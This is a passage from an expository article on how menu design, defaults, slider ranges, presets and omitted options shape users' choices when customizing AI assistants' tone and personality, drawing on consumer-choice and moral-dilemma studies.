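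Option framing may also help explain why customers who started from a preset bought more features. If the presets were well equipped, refining one partly meant removing features.

### Trying different controls on a chatbot

Few experiments have compared ways of customizing an AI, and those few are small. Thu and Kocaballi (2025), in *From Prompting to Partnering*, showed six people a mock-up of ChatGPT with a panel for adjusting length, tone and temperature (how random the wording is). Participants followed a guided task, and the panel did not control a working model.

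*Steerable Chatbots* (Bo, Passarella-Ward and colleagues, 2026) tested a working chatbot with 14 participants. Activation steering pushed the chatbot's recommendations towards one of two poles, such as budget and luxury, with a strength from −100 to 100. Each participant tried three ways of setting the strength, and an ordinary chatbot without steering, while looking for gifts, vacations, restaurants and recipes.

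The experiment compared types of control rather than versions of the same menu. Bo and colleagues did not vary the slider's default or range, or test presets or the order of settings. Each task involved one dimension, and none involved warmth or bluntness. Sessions lasted up to an hour, and participants rated their preferences before the tasks, so the results can't show whether using a control changed what people wanted.

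The researchers measured the correlation between those ratings and the preferences expressed in the chatbot's replies. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match, and 0 would mean no linear relationship. They also counted how many participants said they would be most likely to use each version again.

| Version | How it worked | Correlation with the user's own ratings | Number of people who favored it |
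|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The user described what they wanted | 0.11 | 0 |
| Select | The user could move a slider at any time | 0.46 | 6 |
| Calibrate | The user compared pairs of replies before the conversation | 0.59 | 3 |
| Learn | The system adjusted the strength based on the user's messages | 0.26 | 5 |

The slider and the calibration step matched people's stated preferences better than prompting did. But Bo and colleagues acknowledge that the ordinary chatbot was a weak baseline because it gave users no help in describing what they wanted. All four versions also ran on a small model, so a stronger one might have interpreted plain requests better.

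Average ratings of satisfaction, control and likelihood of use did not differ significantly between the ordinary chatbot and any of the others. Individual participants often strongly preferred one steered version, but they disagreed about which. Those who liked the slider wanted to be in control, while those who liked Learn preferred to talk and let the system work things out. One participant felt judged when Learn displayed what it had inferred. Another objected that the user and the chatbot might interpret a number on the slider differently. With only 14 people, the 6–5–3 split is a poor estimate of how common each view is, but it suggests that no single control would suit everyone.

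Calibration avoids the problem of interpreting a number, but an early answer can limit the later ones. The user sees two replies written at different strengths. If she slightly prefers reply B, the strength of A moves halfway towards that of B. For example, if A starts at −60 and B at 60, A moves to 0. If she then slightly prefers A, B moves to 30. If calibration stops there, she gets the average of the two strengths, 15. But if her first answer was a mistake, further adjustments of this kind can never take her below 0.

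One participant's calibration ended at −75, close to the budget end of the scale, although they wanted more expensive gifts. They had to keep asking for luxury options during the conversation, and the chatbot responded to those requests. A company that looked only at the saved setting would have recorded a preference for cheap presents.

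## The range of a slider and the neighbouring options

Adding an option to a menu can change how many people choose the existing ones, even if almost nobody picks the new one. People often judge an option by comparing it with the others. An option can become more popular because it is in the middle (the compromise effect) or because the menu also includes a clearly worse version of it (the attraction effect). People may also take the range of a slider as a hint about which level would suit them.

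### Why the middle option gains

In *Choice in Context*, Simonson and Tversky (1992) asked students to choose between cameras from a shopping catalogue. When the options were a basic model for $169.99 and a better one for $239.99, half the students chose each. Another group could also choose a top model for $469.99, and 22% of them chose the basic camera, 57% the middle one and 21% the top one.

The basic camera lost more than half its share when the top model was added. Among students who chose one of the two cheaper cameras, the proportion choosing the middle one rose from 50% to 72%. If people simply chose the camera they valued most, the top model should have taken buyers mainly from the middle one, because someone willing to pay $469.99 for extra features would probably have picked the $239.99 camera over the basic one.

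Simonson and Tversky's explanation extends the idea that people weigh losses more heavily than gains to comparisons between options, where an option's disadvantages count for more than its advantages. Suppose each step up a warmth slider adds one point of warmth and removes one point of brevity. A user values the two equally but counts every disadvantage double. If she compares Default with More, each scores 1 − 2 = −1, so they tie. If the company adds a level called Much more, Default scores −1 against More and 2 − 4 = −2 against Much more, for a total of −3. Much more also totals −3. More is only one step from each of the others, so it totals −2 and she chooses it, even though she values warmth the same as before.

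In ChatGPT's tone controls, the default is also the middle option, between Less and More. Someone who stays there may be keeping the default, avoiding the extremes or choosing the level that suits them. OpenAI could tell the first two reasons apart by giving some users two extra levels above More, which would put More in the middle and leave the default where it was.

People sometimes avoid one extreme more than the other. In another experiment by Simonson and Tversky, students divided almost evenly between a $39.99 Emerson cassette player and a $149.99 Sony. When the researchers added a $64.99 Sony, 9% chose the Emerson and 43% chose the $149.99 Sony. The students seemed to mind having the lowest quality more than paying the highest price. People might likewise be more reluctant to choose the coldest level on a warmth slider than the warmest. If so, adding levels in between would shift choices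 towards the warm end.

An option can have this effect even when nobody can choose it. Simonson and Tversky describe an earlier experiment in which people chose between a 12-hour battery and a 14-hour one that was more likely to corrode. 66% chose the 12-hour battery when the list also showed an unavailable 10-hour one, but only 40% did when it showed an unavailable 16-hour one instead. Apps often display settings reserved for paying customers, and a greyed-out "Very warm" might make "More" look moderate to users on the free plan.

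Some people may also be more drawn to the middle than others. *How Context Affects Choice* (Thomadsen, Rooderkerk and colleagues, 2018) cites a study of twins which found that the tendency to choose compromise options is partly heritable. A user with every control in the middle may have moderate tastes, or may just tend to pick the middle of any list.

### A worse neighbour

To test the attraction effect, Simonson and Tversky told students that some of them would receive $6, which they could swap for a pen. When the only pen was an elegant Cross pen, 36% chose it. When the researchers also offered an unattractive pen from a lesser-known brand, 46% chose the Cross pen and 2% chose the other. One student in ten received what they had picked, so the choice was partly real. But with just over 100 students in each group, the 10-point rise could be due to chance.

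If adding a worse pen leads more people to choose the Cross pen over the money, that breaks a basic rule of economic models of choice. Someone who prefers the money to the Cross pen should still prefer it when the worse pen is added. Under that rule, the new pen could draw people away from the other two options but could not increase the number who choose either one.

The attraction effect is more relevant to lists of presets than to sliders, because a slider rarely has a level that everyone would consider worse than the one beside it. ChatGPT's Candid and Cynical presets may be an example. For someone who wants frank criticism but dislikes sarcasm, Cynical is roughly a worse version of Candid. Seeing Cynical on the list might make Candid more appealing relative to, say, Efficient, whether or not OpenAI intended this.

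### Inferring a level from the range

A user may know that she likes assistants a bit warmer than most people do, without knowing what level of warmth that is. If she assumes that the slider covers the range of people's tastes, she can use her place in that range to pick a setting, much as a person of average build orders a medium shirt without knowing its measurements.

Suppose a researcher can measure an assistant's warmth on a scale from 0 to 10, while users see only a slider with five unnumbered positions. If the slider runs from *L* to *H* in equal steps, position *k* produces a warmth of *L* + (*k* − 1)(*H* − *L*)/4. A user picks the fourth position because it is a bit above the middle. She gets a warmth of 5 if the slider runs from 2 to 6, and 7 if it runs from 4 to 8.

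A user who knew she wanted a warmth of 5 would pick the fourth position on the first slider and the second on the warmer one. A user who relied partly on an option's rank on the slider and partly on a remembered level of warmth might pick the third position on the warmer slider and get 6.

This makes usage figures hard to interpret. Suppose users' ideal levels are spread evenly from 2 to 6. If everyone chooses by rank, about a fifth will choose each position on either slider, even though those with the warmer slider get an assistant two points warmer. If everyone instead knows their ideal level, 62.5% of those with the warmer slider will choose its lowest position, because it is the closest to any ideal below 4.5. A company could therefore conclude that its range was wrong if most users chose one end, but an even spread would not show that the range was right.

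Prelec, Wernerfelt and Zettelmeyer (1997), in *The Role of Inference in Context Effects*, estimated how much of the effect of neighbouring options comes from this kind of reasoning. They ran a standard experiment on these effects and measured where people thought the available products lay on a line from low price and quality to high. From these judgments they calculated how far choices would shift through inference alone. Inference accounted for two thirds of the average effect and about half of the variation in the effect between product categories.

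The inference is reasonable if the company chose the range to match its users' tastes. Thomadsen and colleagues describe Wernerfelt's argument that the compromise effect can be rational because people can use the options on sale to learn what is likely to suit them. The inference misleads people if the company chose the range for another reason. For example, a company might add warmer levels because users who choose them keep their subscriptions longer.

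The psychologist Norbert Schwarz and colleagues found a similar effect in surveys in the 1980s. They asked people how much television they watched each day, and people reported watching more when the range of answers covered longer times. The researchers concluded that people treat the middle of a range as typical. People given the range of shorter times, whose answers fell near the top, also rated television as a more important part of their leisure. A user near the top of a warmth slider might likewise decide that she has an unusual liking for warmth.

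Inference is a less convincing explanation when the earlier options contain no useful information. Simonson and Tversky had students choose between gifts that combined cash with coupons for free books or CDs. Students first saw pairs of gifts in which each extra coupon meant giving up either $5 or $15 in cash, depending on their group. Everyone then chose between gifts in which an extra coupon meant giving up $10. Of those who had seen the $5 pairs, 73% chose the gift with more cash, compared with 47% of those who had seen the $15 pairs. Students couldn't learn from the earlier pairs how much they would enjoy a book, so the pairs seem to have worked by contrast, making $10 look like a lot or a little. Similarly, someone who has just switched from a gushing assistant may find another assistant's standard setting cold.

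To reduce these influences, a company would need to know which one was affecting users. If users infer their level from the range, the company could tell them how warm each position is, or how the range compares with those of other assistants. An explanation would reduce the effect of contrast less, because the gift-choosers already knew what $10 was worth.

### Do the effects hold up?

*Where are the context effects?*, a meta-analysis of 23 papers with 29,538 observations, found that both effects reliably change the popularity of one option relative to another, but only weakly increase its share of all choices. In the camera experiment, the middle camera's share relative to the basic one rose by 22 points, but its share of all choices rose by only 7, because some people chose the top model. So if a company adds Much more to a slider, the number of users on More might hardly change, even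 though some users have moved from Default to More and others from More to Much more.

The attraction effect has drawn the most criticism. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, argue that it occurs mainly when researchers describe options in numbers. They ran 38 studies. The effect appeared in four of the five that showed participants only numbers, in two of the five that combined numbers with pictures or words, and in none of the 27 that let people experience at least one attribute more directly, for example by tasting a drink or looking at a photograph.

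Some of the studies kept the options the same and varied only how people saw them. In one, people chose between a 73% chance of winning $12 and a 28% chance of winning $33, with or without a clearly worse 28% chance of $30. In another, they chose between a good television for $503 and an average one for $350, with or without a poor one for $339.

| Option that should gain | How people saw the odds or picture quality | Share without the worse option | Share with the worse option |
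|---|---|---|---|
| 28% chance of $33 | Number | 21% | 37% |
| 28% chance of $33 | Shaded part of a wheel | 34% | 35% |
| $350 television | Number | 33% | 57% |
| $350 television | Photograph | 53% | 35% |

When the study used photographs, the worse television seemed to put people off the average one, but Frederick and colleagues did not find this again when they repeated it with about 4,000 web users. The drop was clearer for bottled water, where Volvic Spring Water's share fell from 70% to 52% when the researchers added a brand called Duck Fart Spring Water. Adding an unappealing option can apparently make a similar one less popular, so an unpleasant preset might do the same to a preset it resembles.

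Frederick and colleagues also failed to replicate two of Simonson and Tversky's experiments. Simonson replied in *Vices and virtues of misguided replications* that the attraction effect naturally disappears when people care more about something else, or don't notice that one option is worse than another. He maintained that well-designed studies often find the effect, including when price is one of the attributes. Even if he is right, the effect should be weak for users who already have strong feelings about an assistant's tone.

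Later work suggests that the effect can occur without numbers. Brendl, Atasoy and Samson (2022) point out in *Preferential Attraction Effects With Visual Stimuli* that people show a smaller version of it when they judge the size of shapes. The paper distinguishes visual attributes that differ in amount from those that differ in kind. An assistant's settings include both, since reply length is an amount and Professional and Quirky differ in kind.

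The largest of these tests, *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect* (Hasan, Liu and colleagues, 2025), recruited 2,293 people and varied how it displayed products such as laptops and paper towels. The attraction effect appeared in 23 of 24 versions of the display. On average, people chose the option with a worse neighbour about 1.5 times as often as its rival. The effect was weaker with bar charts than with numbers, and weakest when the rival stood between the favoured option and its worse neighbour. These results don't contradict the finding that the effect vanished when people tasted the drinks, because even a bar chart shows quality as an exact amount.

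The position of the options could matter for presets too. In OpenAI's list, Quirky and Efficient come between Candid and Cynical. Putting Candid and Cynical side by side might strengthen any attraction effect.

However, a recent test found no overall compromise effect (*p* = 0.38), although it did find the attraction effect (*p* = 0.01). In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) had 501 people make imaginary choices between printers, televisions and phone plans. An unplanned analysis did find the compromise effect among people who took longer to choose. In the charity experiments by White and colleagues, by contrast, defaults had more influence on quick decisions. If both results hold, getting users to slow down would reduce the influence of the default but might make them more likely to choose a middle option.

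Peng and colleagues also gave the same choices to "digital twins", language models that were each given one participant's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. The twins showed no attraction effect, and adding an extreme option made them less likely to choose the middle one. A company that tests its menus on simulated users could therefore misjudge how real users would respond. The project also repeated the organ donation question from 2003 and found no default effect among the human participants, although a default did affect their choice of energy supplier.

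The effect of adding an option also depends on how researchers ask about preferences. *Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay Less Than Preferences* reports 22 studies of the attraction effect and other influences on choice. In one, some participants chose between a five-star restaurant 25 minutes away and a four-star one 15 minutes away. Adding a one-star restaurant, also 15 minutes away, raised the share choosing the four-star one from 33% to 63%. Other participants said how much they would pay for dinner at each restaurant. Without the one-star option, only 2% would pay more for the four-star restaurant than for the five-star one. With it, 6% would, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

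The researchers' explanation is that thinking about payment reminds people of what similar things cost, which gives them a standard from outside the menu. When they described apartments only by travel times to work and the supermarket, which are a poor guide to rent, adding a worse apartment had similar effects on choices and on what people would pay. Warmth has no familiar market price either, so asking subscribers what they would pay for a warmer assistant may not remove the menu's influence on their answers.

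Most of this evidence comes from one-off choices in surveys. Devine, Goulding and colleagues (2025) note in *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making* that relatively little research has looked for the attraction effect in real purchases. People who use a setting every day have more chances to notice that it doesn't suit them.

### Trying a setting before choosing it

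Users of an AI assistant can try a setting in seconds, unlike someone ordering a camera from a catalogue. If a user has a fairly stable preference for how warm replies should be, reading some should help her recognize it and depend less on the slider's range.

The user who faces the slider from 4 to 8 estimates her preferred warmth as 7 based on her rank, but as 5 based on her memory of other assistants. A standard way to combine two independent estimates is to weight each by 1/variance, where a larger variance means more uncertainty. If the variance is 4 for her memory and 1 for her rank, her best guess is (5 × 1/4 + 7 × 1)/(1/4 + 1) = 6.6. If she then tries several levels and this reduces the variance of her estimate from memory to 1/4, her best guess becomes (5 × 4 + 7 × 1)/(4 + 1) = 5.4. The range still raises her guess, but by 0.4 points instead of 1.6.

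The closest evidence that trying helps comes from the 27 studies in which people could taste, see or otherwise experience what they were choosing. But these studies tested only the attraction effect, not the compromise effect or the range of a slider. Simonson and Tversky found that the compromise effect persisted after students had reviewed five cameras, including all three from the experiment. However, those students had only looked at catalogue entries, so they had learned what was on the market but not which camera they would enjoy using.

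Adding numbers may undo some of the benefit. In another of their television studies, Frederick and colleagues showed everyone photographs of the picture quality, which some people rated before choosing and others rated afterwards. Adding the worse television raised the average one's share from 34% to 41% among people who rated first, but only from 34% to 37% among those who chose first, a rise that could be chance. An assistant that displayed "warmth: 7/10" beside a sample reply might similarly encourage users to compare the numbers instead of the replies.

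A short trial can also mislead. Encouragement that is pleasant in one reply may be tiresome by the twentieth. Someone who starts at the warm end may find the next level down cold by contrast. A user whose ideal is 3 cannot reach it on a slider that starts at 4, even if she tries every position.

A company could test whether trying settings helps users find the level of warmth they like by randomly giving them a warmth slider that runs either from 2 to 6 or from 4 to 8. Half of each group would see a sample reply change as they moved the slider, and the other half would see only the positions. If people without samples choose by position within the range, they will pick similar positions on both sliders, and the two groups' average warmth settings will differ by about two points. If the samples help, people who see them will choose different positions on the two sliders but similar levels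 of warmth.

The company could then hide the slider and ask everyone to choose between two replies that give the same advice, one with a warmth of 5 and one with a warmth of 7. The people who had seen no samples would be the most informative, because they would not yet have read a reply at the level they chose. If those with the warmer slider preferred the warmer reply more often, the range would have influenced what they liked as well as where they set the slider.

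## Options and dimensions the menu leaves out

Users can't pick an option that isn't on the menu, and their settings won't show that they wanted it. For example, none of ChatGPT's tone controls sets how readily it disagrees or admits that it is unsure. OpenAI therefore can't count the users who would choose more disagreement the way it can count those who chose fewer emoji. A dispute over self-driving cars provides the clearest evidence of how much a missing option can matter in a choice about AI.

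### Whom should a self-driving car spare?

In *The Moral Machine Experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) asked visitors to a website how a self-driving car should behave when it can't save everyone. Each accident had two possible outcomes, one if the car stayed on course and one if it swerved, and visitors clicked the outcome they preferred. The accidents varied in nine ways, including how many people would die and their age, sex, fitness and social status. Visitors from 233 countries and territories made 39.61 million decisions.

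The researchers used these decisions to estimate how much each feature affected whom people spared. Visitors were 49 percentage points more likely to spare the young than the old. They also favored women, fit people and people of high status, though less strongly. A German ethics commission had said in 2017 that cars should make no distinctions based on personal features such as age. Awad and colleagues warned that governments following this rule would face a strong backlash when a car sacrificed children.

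Visitors had no way to say that the car should ignore age or sex. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested the effect of adding that option. They asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain about eight features, one at a time. Half the participants, chosen at random, had to say which of two groups the car should kill. The other half could also say that the car should treat the lives of both groups equally. When people had to choose between men and women, 87.7% saved the women, but when equal treatment was an option, 97.9% chose it. Equal treatment was the most common answer for every feature except the number of lives.

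These two results are compatible. If the two halves of the sample were alike, at least 87% of those who favored equal treatment would have saved the women if forced to choose ((0.877 − 0.021)/0.979). The forced choice shows a real tendency to break ties in favor of women, but hardly anyone wanted cars to follow it as a rule. Similarly, if an assistant's only two personalities were Flattering and Harsh, most users might pick Flattering even if nearly all of them wanted something plainer.

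Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, objected that the first two options mention killing, while the third mentions only equal treatment. The third option could just as accurately say that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people", but fewer people would choose that. Bigman and Gray had run a second study with more neutral wording, in which the car decided whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Most people still chose this option on the questions about sex, fitness and status. But on half of the questions, the reply notes, support for equality was 16 to 27 points lower than in the first study.

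Awad and colleagues also argue that visitors who thought cars should ignore age could have ignored it themselves and decided on other grounds. That was possible on the website, where accidents differed in at least two ways, but not in Bigman and Gray's forced choice. The website's method also has the advantage of measuring which considerations people put first when they conflict. Questions about one feature at a time can measure which rules people endorse, but not these priorities.

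The reply includes data from 585,531 visitors who had used sliders to say how much each feature should matter, with the midpoint meaning that both groups should be treated equally. For status, visitors' earlier forced choices had favored the well-off, but the most common slider position was the midpoint. For age, the most common position still favored the young. However, each slider started at an estimate based on that visitor's forced choices, so the lack of an equal-treatment option there may have influenced the sliders too. The pattern was the same among people who had moved the slider, but people who change a setting often stay close to where it started.

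One of Bigman and Gray's own questions also left out an option. They asked 993 people to choose between a car whose decisions were based only on things like the number of lives at stake and one whose decisions were also based on age, sex and status, and 89.9% chose the first. Neither option suited someone who wanted the car to spare children but ignore status.

Adding a "treat both equally" option leaves another problem, because it doesn't specify what the car should do. *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman, 2025) replaced that option with three specific rules, each in a separate question: stay on course, choose at random, or alternate between the two groups. Support for ignoring age was much lower than in the earlier studies, while support for ignoring sex remained high.

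| Third option | Chose it over sparing the young or the old | Chose it over sparing women or men |
|---|---|---|
| Treat both equally | 77.3% | 97.9% |
| Decide without considering personal features | 61.1% | 92.6% |
| A specific rule (average of the three) | 41.2% | 89.5% |

The last study had only 102 participants, and Paulo and colleagues caution against comparing the age figures directly. Still, the results suggest that a vague option can attract people who would reject it once they knew what it involved. For example, most users would probably switch on a setting called "Honest", but fewer might choose one called "Tells you when your work is bad".

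### Listing options separately or together

A menu can also group several options under one entry. When people divide money or several choices among categories, they tend to spread them evenly, so splitting a category in two usually increases its total share. Psychologists call this partition dependence. *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation* (Fox, Ratner and Lieb, 2005) reports the effect when people divided money among beneficiaries and when students chose snacks from a menu that listed fruits and vegetables either together or separately.

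Suppose a company asks users to divide 100 points among the qualities they want in an assistant, and each answer falls halfway between the user's real priorities and an even split. One user thinks honesty deserves 40 points. If the list is warmth, enthusiasm, formatting, emoji and honesty, an even split would give honesty 20 points, so she gives it 30. If the company instead lists style as one entry and divides honesty into disagreeing, admitting uncertainty and correcting mistakes, an even split would give those three 75 points, so she gives them 57.5 in total, although her priorities are the same.

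Fox and colleagues found a weaker effect among people with more relevant experience or stronger preferences. The evidence on experience comes from a study of wine choices. In Peer Community in Registered Reports' *Testing the replicability of diversification bias and partition dependence* (2022), a reviewer criticizes that study for discarding some participants' data and judging expertise by how many bottles people had drunk. Zax, Bass and colleagues repeated another of the original studies, in which people took candy from several bowls. They found no clear evidence of the effect in three experiments with 300 people, though they do not dispute that it occurs elsewhere.

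The way a menu groups its options can change what people choose even when they pick only one item, as a user does with a single preset, and can't spread their choice over several categories. Tannenbaum, Fox and Goldstein tested this in *Partitioning Menus to Nudge Single-item Choice*. They gave 299 people four menus of six items each, and some participants received one of the items they had picked. Each menu listed three items separately and put the other three in a single entry that still named them all. Across the four menus, separate entries raised a category's share of choices by 36 percentage points. For example, 85% of people picked an animal charity when the animal charities had separate entries, compared with 53% when they shared one. Everyone typed the name of the item they wanted, so choosing from a shared entry took no extra work.

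Tannenbaum and colleagues suggest that people take separate entries as a sign of what others choose. In a later study, 154 people also estimated how popular the options were. They rated a category's popularity 23 points higher when its items had separate entries, and this difference statistically accounted for about half of the effect on choices.

ChatGPT has separate controls for warmth and enthusiasm, which are much alike. Frank feedback appears only as part of the Candid preset, and no control covers uncertainty. A new user might reasonably infer that most people care about warmth and few want an assistant that admits doubt. The experiments always named every item somewhere on the menu, so they can't show how people react when one is missing. Some may choose the nearest substitute. A user who wants ChatGPT to challenge her might set warmth to Less and get an assistant that is less warm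 but agrees with her just as much. Her settings would suggest only that she dislikes warmth.

### Eight sliders for a chatbot's personality

*From Fixed to Flexible* (Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested a much longer menu. Sixty people used a chatbot with eight five-point sliders: Decency, Profoundness, Instability, Vibrancy, Engagement, Neuroticism, Serviceability and Subservience. Each person had three conversations, about stress before a deadline, a nightmare, and leading a difficult team. They set all eight sliders before each conversation and could change one after each exchange, with six exchanges in all.

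The researchers sorted participants' settings into groups with a statistical method and used ChatGPT to name the groups. The table lists the largest groups at the end of each conversation, with the sliders that averaged at least 3.5.

| Conversation | Group | Share of participants | Sliders set high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stress | High-Functioning Supportive Partner | 46.7% | Serviceability, Decency, Engagement, Vibrancy, Profoundness |
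| Stress | Calm Reliable Assistant | 38.3% | Serviceability |
| Nightmare | Highly Capable Supportive Partner | 58.3% | Serviceability, Profoundness, Engagement, Decency |
| Leading a team | Stable Reliable Helper | 58.3% | Serviceability, Decency |

People chose different settings for different conversations, which is a good reason not to apply one tone setting to every chat. Serviceability, or helpfulness, was high in all four groups. That is unsurprising, but a hidden instruction may have contributed. The researchers had told the chatbot to hold back its complete answer until the sixth exchange, and one participant found it "annoying how long it took to get the answer". At its highest level, Serviceability meant solving problems quickly and completely. No slider controlled the delay, so some people may have raised Serviceability to get the withheld answer.

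The choice of dimensions also limited what participants could ask for. Jayasiriwardene and colleagues took the dimensions from earlier research on the personality of GPT-3, an older language model. Admitting doubt came under Neuroticism. At level 1 the chatbot was fully confident, at level 3 it occasionally hedged, and at level 5 it was anxious and constantly sought reassurance. A participant who wanted to know when the chatbot was unsure would have had to turn up Neuroticism, and the chatbot would then have hesitated even when it had no reason for doubt. Willingness to challenge the user was at the low end of Subservience.

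When asked which traits were noticeable or relevant, five to eight of the 60 participants picked Neuroticism in each conversation. The researchers conclude that people found it less relevant or less desirable. But people who dislike an insecure chatbot may still want one that admits what it doesn't know. The study could have tested this by replacing Neuroticism with a slider called "Admits uncertainty" for half the participants.

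Participants also saw three example personalities before they started: Warm Supporter, Blunt Expert and Reflective Guide. These may have influenced which combinations seemed sensible. At the start of the stress conversation, about half the participants belonged to a group called Balanced Engaging Guide, but its resemblance to Reflective Guide is weak evidence of copying because ChatGPT generated both the examples and the group names. A comparison group that saw no examples would have been more informative.

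Because participants could make only one change at a time, at most five changes could affect a later reply, so at least three of the eight sliders had to stay at their first level throughout the conversation. Engagement and Decency changed least, and the researchers recommend that assistants guarantee these qualities, along with Serviceability, by default. But participants may have wanted to adjust them too and used their few changes on other sliders. Many asked to move several sliders at once. A quarter of participants said moving a slider had made little difference.

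On a five-point scale, participants' average trust in AI systems in general was 3.57 before the study, and their average trust in this chatbot was 3.85 afterwards. People might trust a chatbot that has just helped them more than they trust AI in general, even if it has no sliders. The study had no control group that used the same chatbot with fixed settings, so it can't show that being able to adjust the personality increased trust.

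### Rules and prompts that users can't change

Companies also keep some behaviour out of users' control. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) describes several levels of instructions. The developer's basic rules, such as bans on harmful content, are at the top, and neither users nor businesses that build on the model can override them. System prompts written by those businesses come next. Style settings and presets are mostly at the bottom, so they work only where they don't conflict with the instructions above them.

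Some of these limits have good reasons. A switch that turned off the rules against harmful content would help people who want to cause harm, and publishing a safeguard can make it easier to get around. But most companies keep their system prompts secret, so someone who asks for blunt replies and still gets compliments can't tell whether she worded the request badly, the model follows instructions poorly, or a hidden instruction overrides hers.

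A system prompt can change while a user's settings stay the same. Neumann and colleagues trace several changes xAI made to a prompt for its assistant Grok during one week in July 2025. One removed an instruction to have a dry sense of humor. Outsiders could follow these changes because xAI publishes the prompt, but a user who had liked the jokes would not have seen any change on a settings page.

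Neumann and colleagues also surveyed 109 people, who overwhelmingly wanted to know what system prompts contain and to have meaningful control over them. Few people would probably say they were against transparency, though, so a better test would be whether they read the prompts or change anything after seeing them.

*I wanted it to feel more personal* (Skjuve, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) asked 169 people about an AI they had customized, most often ChatGPT. Many said customizing it gave them a sense of control and ownership. Some trusted it more because they had set its tone or boundaries, and one said theirs was over 90% accurate. The researchers warn of "pseudo-autonomy", in which users feel they are shaping the AI while the company still controls important parts of its behaviour.

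The questionnaire can't show how common pseudo-autonomy is, because the researchers did not measure how much control participants really had. Some participants clearly did not overestimate their control. One had tried to stop an assistant from agreeing with everything, and found it "quite resistant to my instructions". Another remarked that the underlying system was the same whatever the customization. A researcher could test for pseudo-autonomy by having an app ignore some participants' instructions and asking everyone how much control they felt they had.

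### Do written instructions solve the problem?

Written instructions let users ask for things that no slider covers. In the questionnaire by Skjuve and colleagues, 19% of participants had customized their AI to get more pushback, and some had asked it to admit when it didn't know something. Others wanted it to be less friendly, including one who felt "a bit more in control" when it was colder. A company that looked only at warmth and emoji settings would miss most of these preferences.

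The true demand for pushback could be higher or lower than 19%. Participants described their motives in their own words, so the count misses anyone who would welcome pushback but didn't think to mention it. All participants had also already customized an AI. Of the 1,071 people who began the survey, all of whom had reported using social AI, the researchers screened out 858 who did not answer yes when asked if they had personalized an "AI companion" in a lasting way. Some people who had written instructions for a work assistant may have answered no because they didn't think of it as a companion.

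An empty box works best for people who know what they want and can describe it. Even among these experienced users, about 70% revised their first attempt. Trial and error helps with problems a user notices, such as replies that are too long. It is less likely to help someone who has only used agreeable assistants, because she may take their praise as an honest opinion of her work and see nothing to correct.

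People may also find it harder to describe a preference than to recognize one. The slider that Bo and colleagues tested matched people's stated preferences better than typed requests did. Adding a few sliders for disagreement and uncertainty could therefore help people who would never write an instruction about either. The sliders would also suggest to them that other users want these things, so some of the new demand might come from the menu.

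Examples beside the text box can help users write instructions, but if everyone sees the same few, their instructions may become more alike. A company could draw the examples at random from a long and varied list, and compare what people write after seeing different ones.

Users can also ask the assistant for ideas. In the questionnaire, 41% had involved the AI in its own customization, for example by having it review their instructions. One participant reasoned that it "know[s] more about itself than I do". The assistant may well suggest something the user hadn't considered, but the company trained it, and a model trained to be agreeable might seldom suggest that it disagree with the user more.

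## How making a choice changes later preferences

A user who sets ChatGPT's warmth to More can then set its enthusiasm, headers and emoji. This first choice may influence the others before she has read any replies in the new style.

One way this can happen is preference updating, in which people infer their preferences from a choice they have just made and carry them into later choices. For example, a user picks More on one control, perhaps without much thought, and takes this as a sign that she likes a friendly assistant. So at the next control, she sets enthusiasm to More as well.

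How much a user can infer about her preferences from a choice depends on how she made it. Say a warmth menu offers only More and Less, and she starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that she likes warm replies. If 70% of people who like warmth and 30% of other people pick More, picking it should raise her estimate to 70%. But if More is the default, and 90% of people who like warmth and 80% of other people end up on it, keeping it should raise her estimate only to 53%. Rejecting that default should change her estimate more, lowering it to 33%, close to the 30% she would have reached by picking Less on a menu without a default.

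Two other effects can push the next choice in the opposite direction. One is contrast with an earlier menu: a $10 sacrifice can look large to someone who has just been considering $5 ones. The other is balancing, where people offset one choice with another to stay near an overall target. Someone who has turned warmth up might turn emoji down to keep the assistant from being too effusive. The second choice reflects all of these effects together, so what looks like a weak carry-over could be two strong effects cancelling out.

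### Hotels, rental cars and sofas

Donkers and colleagues predicted that accepting a default would weaken preference updating and contrast, because both depend on thinking about the first choice. They expected it to affect balancing less, since money spent on a default reduces the budget by the same amount. In three experiments, people made two imaginary purchases in a row. The default did not noticeably change the first purchase in any of them, so differences in the second came more from how people had made the first choice than from what they had chosen.

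The first experiment, with 2,391 people, measured contrast. Everyone chose between a three-star hotel in Montreal for $129 a night and a four-star one for $159. Most had already chosen a hotel in Toronto, where the four-star hotel cost either $5 or $150 more than the three-star one. After the $5 difference, 38.2% chose the four-star hotel in Montreal, compared with 66.7% after the $150 difference. When the researchers preselected the more attractive hotel in Toronto, the gap shrank from 28.5 percentage points to 15.6.

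The other two experiments tested for preference updating. In one, 1,589 people chose a hotel and then a rental car. Over 90% took the four-star hotel, which cost only $5 more. In the other, 1,566 people chose a sofa frame and then its fabric. Control groups chose the car or the fabric first.

| What people did first | Share choosing the luxury car | Share choosing the more expensive fabric |
|---|---|---|
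| Nothing | 31.6% | 75.9% |
| Chose a hotel or frame with no default | 45.1% | 77.1% |
| Chose a hotel or frame with the expensive option preselected | 33.3% | 68.9% |

Actively choosing the better hotel made people more likely to choose the better car, but preselecting a hotel for them removed almost all of this effect. Seeing a luxury hotel can't explain the increase, because people with a preselected hotel saw the same options. But the preselected hotel was also labeled "Recommended for you!", so the experiment can't separate the effect of the default from the effect of the recommendation.

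In the sofa experiment, which had no such label, choosing a frame without a default hardly changed the overall popularity of the expensive fabric. Donkers and colleagues suggest that buyers of the expensive frame became more likely to choose the expensive fabric, while buyers of the cheap frame became less likely to. Preselecting the expensive frame lowered the average price of the finished sofa from $1,490 to $1,474, because fewer people then chose the expensive fabric.

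People who rejected the expensive default frame also chose the cheap fabric more often than people who had picked the cheap frame without a default (54.3% vs. 45.7%). Turning down a default may therefore affect later choices more than an ordinary choice does. This comparison is weaker evidence than the others because it includes only people who picked the cheap frame, and the default may have changed which people did so.

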